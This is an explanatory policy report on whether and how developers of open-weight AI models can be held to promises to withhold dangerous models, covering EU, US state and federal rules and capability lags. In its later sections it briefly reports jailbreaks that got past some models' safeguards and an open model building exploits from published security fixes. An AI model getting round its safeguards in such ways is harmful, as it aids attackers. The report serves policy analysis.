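Black Forest Labs, a German company, publishes the weights of some of its FLUX image generators. People can misuse these models to make fake or sexual pictures of real people, but they can't explain how to grow a pathogen or break into a network. A pledge about catastrophic risks would not address the harm the models can do. A more relevant rule is the EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which began to apply on December 2, 2026.

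Aleph Alpha, also German, published Pharia-1, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in 2024. Public research projects have built larger models. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, in September 2025, along with its training data and code. The EU-funded EuroLLM project has published one with 9 billion. All these models were well behind the frontier when they came out. The pledge would probably not cover a specialised biology model from one of these groups either.

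### Where the open-source exemption ends

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation, but they must still meet the other two requirements.

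To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. Constantin explains that the licence must not forbid commercial use or set user thresholds. Mistral Large 3 should meet the licence condition, since the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records an Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Spark Open probably fails it, because large companies need a separate agreement with Meta. Franzen reported that Mistral would publish Large 4 under a custom licence, so whether that model meets the condition depends on the licence's terms.

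A model loses the exemption entirely if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. It does if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its capabilities or number of users.

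The limit of 10²⁵ operations leaves out most small models. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each parameter in use and each token of training text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, not far below the limit. A model with 31 billion parameters, the size of the largest Gemma 4, would need about 54 trillion tokens to reach it. Whether a small model with unusually dangerous abilities is covered therefore depends largely on whether the Commission notices and designates it.

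Large 4 is probably above the limit. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, for roughly two months according to Franzen. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, so all of them running at full capacity for 60 days would do about 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Training would have crossed the limit if it used a fifth of that capacity. Large training runs often use 30 to 40%, but models like Large 4, which activate only some of their parameters at a time, tend to use less. The estimate is therefore uncertain, and it doesn't include the extra training in October.

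On its legal pages, Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk. No public classification of Large 4 had turned up by December 5. If Large 4 is over the limit for systemic risk, Mistral has to meet the full duties whatever licence it chose.

### How a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable

The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, but it gives little detail on how. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out a procedure. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

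A signatory works through these steps:

1. It identifies the severe risks its model could pose. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of those, it defines measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. It also explains which results it would accept and why.
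3. It tests the model, trying to bring out as much ability as a likely attacker could. In most cases independent evaluators must test it too.
4. It compares the results with the tiers and allows a safety margin, in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or users get around the mitigations.
5. It goes ahead only if it judges each risk, and the risks taken together, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must add mitigations and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it.

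Suppose a company decides not to publish any model that can complete at least five of ten simulated attacks on a corporate network. After fine-tuning, its new model completes four. Without a margin, the company could publish the weights. But if it thinks a skilled attacker might get the model to complete two more, it should treat the result as six and hold the model back.

METR's sample framework shows companies how to apply the Code, including the comparison with risk tiers. In an earlier version, METR called for independent verification of high-stakes decisions, which would be especially valuable for open-weight models.

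The Code addresses open release more directly than the Seoul text does. Signatories must make their mitigations robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how they plan to distribute the model. Refusal training should therefore do little to meet this requirement when a company publishes weights. The Code lists delaying publication of the weights as one possible mitigation. The rule very likely covers publication, since the Act's preamble mentions direct download as a way of placing a model on the market.

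The procedure's weak point is that each company defines its own tiers and decides what risk is acceptable. Two companies could both follow it, test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions.

### Who signed

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, had more than twenty names, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Mistral. The directory entry *Mistral AI* dates Mistral's signature to July. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

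Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was on the wrong path on AI. The Act still applies to Meta, so if Muse Spark Open poses systemic risk, Meta must carry out the same assessment and mitigation as signatories and show in some other way that it has done so. The Commission has said that companies that don't sign the Code may receive more requests for information.

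### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Developers have had to comply since August 2, 2025, but the Office could not penalise anyone until August 2026. For models that were already on the market, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale or distribution (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million.

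The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Euractiv asked Mistral and Meta whether they had received requests, but neither had answered when it published *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on August 26.

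Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the questions concerned protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring of a model's use after launch. Most of these questions suit closed models better than open ones. The useful question for an open developer is what it tested before publishing the model.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to go beyond requests to evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

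That capacity is small. The evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The European Commission also sought outside experts' advice on how to evaluate systemic-risk models (*Call for participants*), so the methods are still developing.

For open weights, the timing of enforcement matters more than the size of the fine. The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release. A signatory normally sends the Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, though in some cases the full report can follow up to 15 working days later. If the Office then found the risk unacceptable, it could order the developer to take the weights down, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. A large fine might still make the next developer more careful.

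### The Code beside a voluntary clause

The table sets the Code against version 2 of Meta's framework, one of the more detailed voluntary clauses.

| Part of the clause | Meta's framework, version 2 | Code of Practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that meet Meta's definition of Frontier AI | Those with systemic risk under the Act |
| Trigger | Deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | The company does not judge the risks acceptable, after a safety margin |
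| Tests | Meta chooses them; fine-tuning required for open releases | The company chooses them within set standards; outside evaluators in most cases |
| Required action | Reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before deployment | Reduce the risk to an acceptable level before going ahead; withhold, restrict or recall if necessary |
| Who decides | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The company, but the AI Office can intervene |
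| Changes and exits | Meta can rewrite it | The company can revise its own framework, with reasons, and must inform the AI Office; it can leave the Code but not the Act |

Meta's text is more specific than the Code about what would trigger withholding a model. It is public, describes threat scenarios and gives a few numbers. The Code, which Mistral signed and Meta did not, lets each company set its own scenarios and tiers, and the company may share its full framework only with the AI Office. The public can therefore say more about when Meta should withhold a model than about when Mistral should.

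The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a signatory must assign inside the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. Whoever gives that assurance should report to the board or a similar independent body. Meta's framework has no comparable independent check.

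The largest difference is in the last row. Meta can loosen its framework the week before a release without breaking a promise. A signatory that did the same with its tiers would have to justify the change to a regulator, and would still have a duty to mitigate systemic risk.

A developer can try to avoid that duty by staying out of the European market. Meta's licences for the Llama 3.2 vision models and for Llama 4 gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU, after Meta complained that regulation there was unpredictable. This restriction may help a developer argue that it never placed the model on the European market, but it does not stop anyone from misusing a copy.

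## Who can hold a company to its promise?

California's attorney general can penalise a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and New York's will be able to from January 1, 2027. Neither can stop the developer from rewriting the framework first. Employees, outside reviewers and the public can't stop a rewrite either, though they can embarrass the developer over it.

### People inside the company

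The people who decide whether to withhold a model often also control the rules for that decision. At Meta, the two officers who can approve a release also confirm changes to those rules. OpenAI's leadership can act without its advisory group, and Google hasn't named the people who accept its safety cases. These insiders see the test results first and can stop a release immediately, so they are the most effective check when they want to be. But an officer who wants to publish a model can judge its risk acceptable or change the standard for acceptable risk.

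California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives some protection to staff who disagree. A developer may not punish an employee who works on risk for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it had independent reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but they need not show a report to an officer accused in it. That exception would matter at Meta, because under its framework complaints go to the officers who approve releases.

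The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, though California's general whistleblower law may help others. Lawfully deleting a withholding clause is not a breach, so a tester who reports the deletion is protected only if they also have good reason to believe the company's activities are dangerous. Going to the press is not on the list of protected disclosures.

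### Outside reviewers

Neither California nor New York requires an outside review before a model is released. Large developers must describe their approach to using third parties and report how much those parties were involved in testing each new frontier model, but the laws set no minimum level of involvement. Reviewers therefore depend on the company for access, as METR did when it reviewed the gpt-oss tests under a nondisclosure agreement.

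The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor first signed required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state dropped the audit after months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

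Illinois then became the first state to adopt such a rule when its governor signed a law on July 6, 2026. The audits start in January 2028. Auditors must have no financial conflicts, and companies must post a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Auditors will also see unredacted versions of what a company has published, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

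These audits will check whether a company followed its own framework. An auditor should notice if Meta skipped the retraining test it promises for open releases, unless Meta had already removed that promise from its framework. A yearly audit may also come months after a company has published the weights.

### Public reporting and grades

SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the time it deploys a new frontier model, so outsiders may first see the results on the day the weights come out. The summaries can appear in the model card. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can.

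Changes to a public framework are at least easy to detect. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares daily copies of web pages, logged an edit to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page on September 10. The edit only removed a loading indicator and reformatted the title. A similar comparison would detect a deleted sentence, but not the reason for the deletion or any change in a company's internal rules.

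Several groups assess the companies, each on something different. Stelling and colleagues graded the text of twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons, so a company can dispute a particular score. The Midas Project graded whether companies had kept the Seoul pledge, and Zhu tracked how the frameworks changed.

Grades of frameworks cover only companies that have one, so they leave out Mistral and the leading Chinese developers, which is a large gap for open weights. A total score can also hide a failure on the part that matters most. If all 65 criteria had equal weight and two concerned the decision to release a model, a company could get zero on both and still score 97%. Someone who wants to know whether a company would withhold an open model still has to read the relevant clause in its framework.

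### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 came first, and New York later copied much of it in the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Legislature's text of the amended act.

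| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Duty to follow it | Must "write, implement, comply with" and publish it | The same |
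| Changing it | Publish a material change and a justification within 30 days | The same |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who enforces the duty to follow it | The attorney general only | The attorney general, with no right for private citizens to sue |
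| Updating the rules | A state department recommends new definitions each year | A new office can adopt regulations |

The duty to comply makes a voluntary promise enforceable. Once a company publishes a framework that forbids certain releases, breaking that rule can lead to a penalty even if nobody is hurt.

Both laws also make clear that publishing weights counts as deploying a model, which the Seoul pledge left open. They define deploying as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The laws also limit the common excuse that people can already find the same information elsewhere. A company may disregard the risk from such information only if people can find it somewhere "other than a foundation model", so a rival's open model doesn't count.

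However, many open models may be too small for these laws to cover. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time, so by the rule of thumb used earlier for the EU's limit, it would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 400 trillion tokens. The largest Gemma 4 would need about 540 trillion. For comparison, Apertus was trained on 15 trillion. This estimate leaves out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the laws also count, so Muse Spark Open might still qualify, but Gemma very probably doesn't.

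The law is less clear when a company's own framework covers a model below the limit. The penalty applies to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and an attorney general could argue that this includes every promise in the document. The company would reply that the law requires a framework only for models above 10²⁶ operations. California's legislature recognised the wider gap in the law's coverage, noting that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

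The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that must have a framework, whereas the EU can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York also dropped stricter rules that were in the legislature's original text. That text would have required companies to have "reasonable protections" against critical harm and to describe how they tested whether somebody could misuse or modify a model, which is the central question for open weights. It would also have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law has no such ban, so whether a company must ever withhold a model depends on its own framework.

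### Could a company delete the clause before a release?

Under California's SB 53, a company could probably drop its promise and release the model anyway. Suppose a company has promised not to publish any model that lets novices complete more than 30% of a dangerous laboratory procedure. On June 1 its new model reaches 38%. The company deletes the promise on June 2 and publishes the weights on June 3. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment by June 3, and the new framework and a justification by July 2, but it wouldn't have to wait or get anyone's approval before releasing the model. The law also doesn't require a framework to include a promise to withhold models.

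The company would still run some legal risk, because SB 53 does not specify when a change takes effect. If the old promise was still on the company's website on June 3, the attorney general could argue that the company had to comply with the version the public could read. A careful company would therefore publish the new text before releasing the weights.

It would also have to be honest about the change. The law forbids a company from making materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. If the justification mentioned only advances in testing while internal messages showed that managers wanted to get round the 38% result, the attorney general might have a case. But a company that wrote "we no longer think this threshold is necessary" would face much less legal risk.

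New York could make it harder for a company to delete its promise. The state's new office can adopt regulations and may require companies to send it their frameworks. It is uncertain whether the office could also require notice before a change, since the law already gives companies 30 days afterward to publish it.

### Deceptive statements and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. This power has no minimum compute or revenue threshold, so it could reach a small company whose models fall outside both state laws.

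The FTC would have its easiest case against a company that advertised its withholding clause while secretly ignoring it, but it would still have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. A business might well choose a supplier for its safety policy, but someone who downloads free weights probably chooses them for what the model can do. The people most at risk from a dangerous model may never have been customers.

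An honest change of policy is harder to challenge. The closest precedent is a privacy case that the FTC settled in 2004 with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had already collected. Its customers had handed over that data in reliance on the old policy, but few people could say they gave up anything in reliance on a clause about future models.

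The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can order the company to stop. These orders typically last 20 years, and a company that breaks one faces fines. An order requiring a company to follow its withholding clause would be more durable than anything in SB 53.

### Proposals in Congress

Federal law could replace the state rules. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four others introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to committee the same day. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

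The bill would bar states from setting their own rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. In return, large developers would have to undergo yearly audits and follow a published framework that meets federal minimum requirements. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

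The bill would also change which companies count as large developers. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would qualify under the bill, but not under SB 53.

Whether a company could delete its withholding clause would depend mostly on the minimum requirements. If a federal official required every framework to specify when the company withholds a model, the company could no longer remove that part. The summary mentions thresholds and deployment decisions, but not a duty to withhold.

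The largest developers would also need a licensed outside verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Unlike with the Illinois audits, a company could not pass by weakening its own standard. The verifier would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's deployment. For an open model, the suspension would be effective only if it came before the company published the weights, which it could do well within 72 hours.

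Other proposals differ mainly in how they treat state laws. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, opposed that draft but would have welcomed one with a narrower override and somewhat stronger federal powers. Senate negotiators proposed a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

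On November 19, three representatives released an outline of the newest proposal, the SAFE AI Act. It would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would leave states free to go further. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" and said safety should never depend "on a company's promise". The sponsors were still working on the bill's text.

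### Should a company be able to change its promise?

The best argument for letting companies revise their promises is that nobody yet knows which test results should stop a release. Muse Spark 1.1, for example, did very well on one hacking test but completed almost nothing in a harder one. A company that permanently tied its promise to the first test might have to withhold a harmless model or, if it chose a test on which models happen to do badly, keep calling a dangerous model safe.

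Fixed legal limits can also become outdated. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of an earlier California bill worried that its compute threshold would eventually cover routine models but miss smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with required transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Revising a promise can also strengthen it. When Meta rewrote its framework in 2026, it dropped the words "stop development" but covered more models. If companies could never correct their promises, they might make vaguer ones or none.

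The counterargument is that a withholding clause barely constrains a company until a valuable model reaches the threshold, which is also when the company has most reason to change the clause. Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, which fits this concern. The timing of two revisions fits it too. Meta replaced its framework the day before it launched Muse Spark, and OpenAI began rewriting its own the same summer that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

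This evidence shows that promises tend to get weaker, but not yet why. It doesn't show that a company deleted a clause in order to publish a particular model. The deleted words would not have stopped Muse Spark, which was not rated critical, and OpenAI did delay Astra. Zhu's count also can't distinguish a company that dropped a test because it was bad from one that dropped a test because it was inconvenient.

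The weakness matters more now that lawmakers are building on these documents. If a state enforces whatever a company has written, a weaker framework makes the law weaker too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on regulating through published safety frameworks. Three states have such laws, and Michigan and Massachusetts have bills.

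Immature science is a good reason to replace a biology test or change a cutoff score, but a poor reason to drop the promise not to publish a model whose risk is too high. Keeping only that promise fixed would not be enough, because a company could still choose easier tests after seeing the results. The company could prevent this by committing, before testing starts, to apply one version of its framework to the model unless an independent reviewer agreed that a test was broken. Later models could have new rules. California and New York could get part of the same benefit by requiring companies to publish a change 30 days before it applies to a release, instead of up to 30 days after making it.

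## What does one company's restraint achieve if others release?

A company that withholds a model's weights delays public access to its capabilities only until somebody else publishes a model as good. If one is already public, withholding may cause no delay. In December 2026, withholding a model that matched the best closed ones would probably delay public access to that level of general ability by about three months, and to that level of hacking skill by perhaps six.

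### The marginal-risk argument

The case against holding back goes like this:

1. Someone planning harm will use the most helpful model they can get.
2. The weights of a comparable model are already public, and nobody can recall them.
3. If a company withholds its own model, that person will use the public one and get about as much help.
4. Meanwhile, everyone with a legitimate use for the withheld model loses it.
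5. Withholding therefore has a cost and almost no safety benefit, so the company should publish.

On the marginal-risk view, a release matters only for the risk it adds to what public models already pose. A model that helps an attacker no more than the best public model therefore adds no risk, even if it looks dangerous on its own.

Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning for models that only offer what people can already get cheaply and easily, and OpenAI relied partly on it for gpt-oss. But Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available, so a developer that calls a public model "comparable" may not have checked.

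Models with similar scores can differ in how much they cost an attacker to use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. With $1,000, an attacker could attempt 80 such tasks with Opus and more than 3,500 with V4-Pro.

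How many people use a model also matters. Lambert observes that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. A Western release could therefore give many more people an ability even if a Chinese model already offers it. This probably matters more for casual misuse than for determined attackers, who would use either model.

The developer with the best open model cannot argue that attackers already have an equally capable one, unless it counts closed models as available. Z.AI was in that position with GLM-5.3, the most capable open model for hacking. How much closed models already help attackers depends on how well companies guard them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models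 with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Other closed models are easier to misuse. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals on many topics, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. xAI and Google can fix those weaknesses, but Z.AI cannot fix copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

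### How small steps add up

Suppose two companies, A and B, test their models by measuring the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. With a search engine alone, the share is 10%. Each company promises to publish a model only if it raises the share by at most 5 percentage points over the best public model. The companies take turns, with one release every three months.

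| Month | Release | Novices who succeed | Added to the best public tool | Added to a search engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A's first model | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 6 | B's first model | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 9 | A's second model | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 12 | B's second model | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 15 | A's third model | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |
| 18 | B's third model | 34% | 4 points | 24 points |

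Both companies kept their promise every time, yet the success rate more than tripled. Their promises would have barred either company from publishing the last model at the start, because it would have raised the rate by 24 points at once. But each release became the baseline for the next. From month 6, each company could truthfully say that its rival had already published something nearly as dangerous. Wallace and colleagues warned of this kind of drift when they tested gpt-oss.

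A fixed limit would stop the ratchet. If both companies had promised never to publish a model above 25%, B's second model would have stayed closed. Meta's "net new" test is meant to keep the baseline fixed in this way. But if a third company ignored the limit and published a model at 34%, A and B would still be withholding models at 26%, even though releasing them would add nothing to the danger.

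In this example, restraint by one company slows the ratchet but doesn't stop it. If A publishes nothing after its first model, B can reach 18% at month 6, at most 23% at month 12 and at most 28% at month 18, instead of 34%. This depends on B following the five-point rule. The leading Chinese developers have published no such rule, so they could go straight to 34% if they had the model.

The argument becomes circular if companies count unreleased models. Suppose the best public model is at 22%, and companies A and B each have a finished model at 30%. Under the rule, neither may release its model. But if each assumes the other is about to, both can conclude that their own release will add nothing. OpenAI's clause on rivals avoids this by applying only after a rival has released its model.

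### Who is ahead

When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, better Chinese models were already public. Lambert placed it above GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He judged that Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly in half. He wrote that without those two models, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

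That gap had been wide in the spring. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on it, and gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8. The difference of almost 11 points was larger than the average 8-point gap between the best open and closed models. The comparison somewhat exaggerates China's lead, because gpt-oss was eight months older and the index had no score for Gemma 4.

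In the newest measurement, from December 3, Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. If those are the leading Chinese and American open models, the American model trails the Chinese one by 84 days.

For hacking, AISI found in July that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a later measurement by Epoch AI, which used GLM-5.3. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, estimated both kinds of lag for GLM-5.2.

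| Measured by | Date (2026) | Open model | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

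These groups used different tests, so the table cannot show whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which suggests the gap was fairly stable.

Progress can also come in jumps. In July the British and American institutes tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. The most serious outcome was the model running its own code on the target. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. K3's overall score was 32%. By Z.AI's own figures, GLM-5.3 reached 54% on the same benchmark the next month. A company that had looked only at Kimi K3 in July might have expected withholding its own model to cause a much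 longer delay than it would have.

### What a few months buy

Meta's decision to keep the first Muse Spark closed in April probably delayed the open release of a model that capable by two to four months. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above Kimi K2.6, although the margins of error overlap. GLM-5.2 came close in June, judging by CAISI's comparison with an older OpenAI model. Kimi K3 had probably passed Muse Spark by the end of July, since Lambert ranks K3 above a later version of Muse Spark. For biology, the delay may have achieved very little, because at least one open model already did about as well on Meta's tests of the hardest steps.

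By the same reasoning, Meta would have done little for general safety by withholding Muse Spark Open in October. It achieves more by withholding Muse Wonder, which Lambert places close to the best closed models.

A short delay is most useful against hacking, because defenders can fix a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the fix. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.AI published GLM-5.3, with broadly similar skills, four to five months later. Anthropic's model was closed, but an open developer can also give defenders access before it publishes the weights, as Z.AI did for two weeks.

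However, finding a flaw protects people only once the fix reaches their computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users*, describe how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Attackers could therefore use a published fix to work out how to attack people who don't have it yet. A head start helps much more if software makers also ship fixes sooner after publishing them.

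Three months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so a delay does less to help people prepare for a biological attack. It still reduces the time attackers have the model. Suppose a public model adds 0.4 percentage points a year to the chance of an engineered outbreak that kills a million people. Keeping that ability private for three months avoids 0.1 percentage points of risk, or 1,000 expected deaths. These figures are invented, but a brief delay can matter when the possible disaster is large enough. The delay also postpones the model's benefits, including any help it gives to medical research.

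Outsiders know less about how long one company's restraint would delay open access to dangerous biological capabilities. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other dangers. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind two leading closed models on both biological and hacking tasks.

### Zuckerberg's case for wide distribution

Zuckerberg disputes that withholding models is safer. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on August 10, 2026, he argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. He likewise expects widespread access to superhuman hacking skill to improve security, because everyone could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He worries most about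 leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves".

He also thinks that delay is strategically risky. He writes that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable" and that slowing American releases by a month could let foreign models pull ahead. He would instead have labs share unfinished models with the government during training, and lend it engineers, so that it could secure critical systems before release. This would give defenders some of the head start they would get if the models were withheld. If two months matter so much in competition between companies, a head start of that length should also help defenders.

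He is more cautious about biology. He wants labs to keep reducing the risk, but points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would put more effort into controlling physical materials and speeding up cures. He writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear.

That would be a reasonable plan for a model on Meta's servers, but it comes too late for published weights, because people would still have copies of the model used in the first attack whatever Meta did next. The comparison with lawyers also works poorly for biology. Two people with equally good lawyers can answer each other's arguments, but having the model that designed a virus does little to help someone already infected with it.

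Zuckerberg made a similar argument in 2024, saying he expected governments and companies with more computing power to keep weaker bad actors in check. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute replied that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", as Time reported, and that authoritarian states would probably use Meta's models for their own ends. Platformer objected to the 2026 essay for a different reason, that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds the technology when it is also uncertain whether anyone can control it. If the model itself is the danger, spreading it does not help unless competing AI systems restrain each other as he expects.

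### Do defenders gain more?

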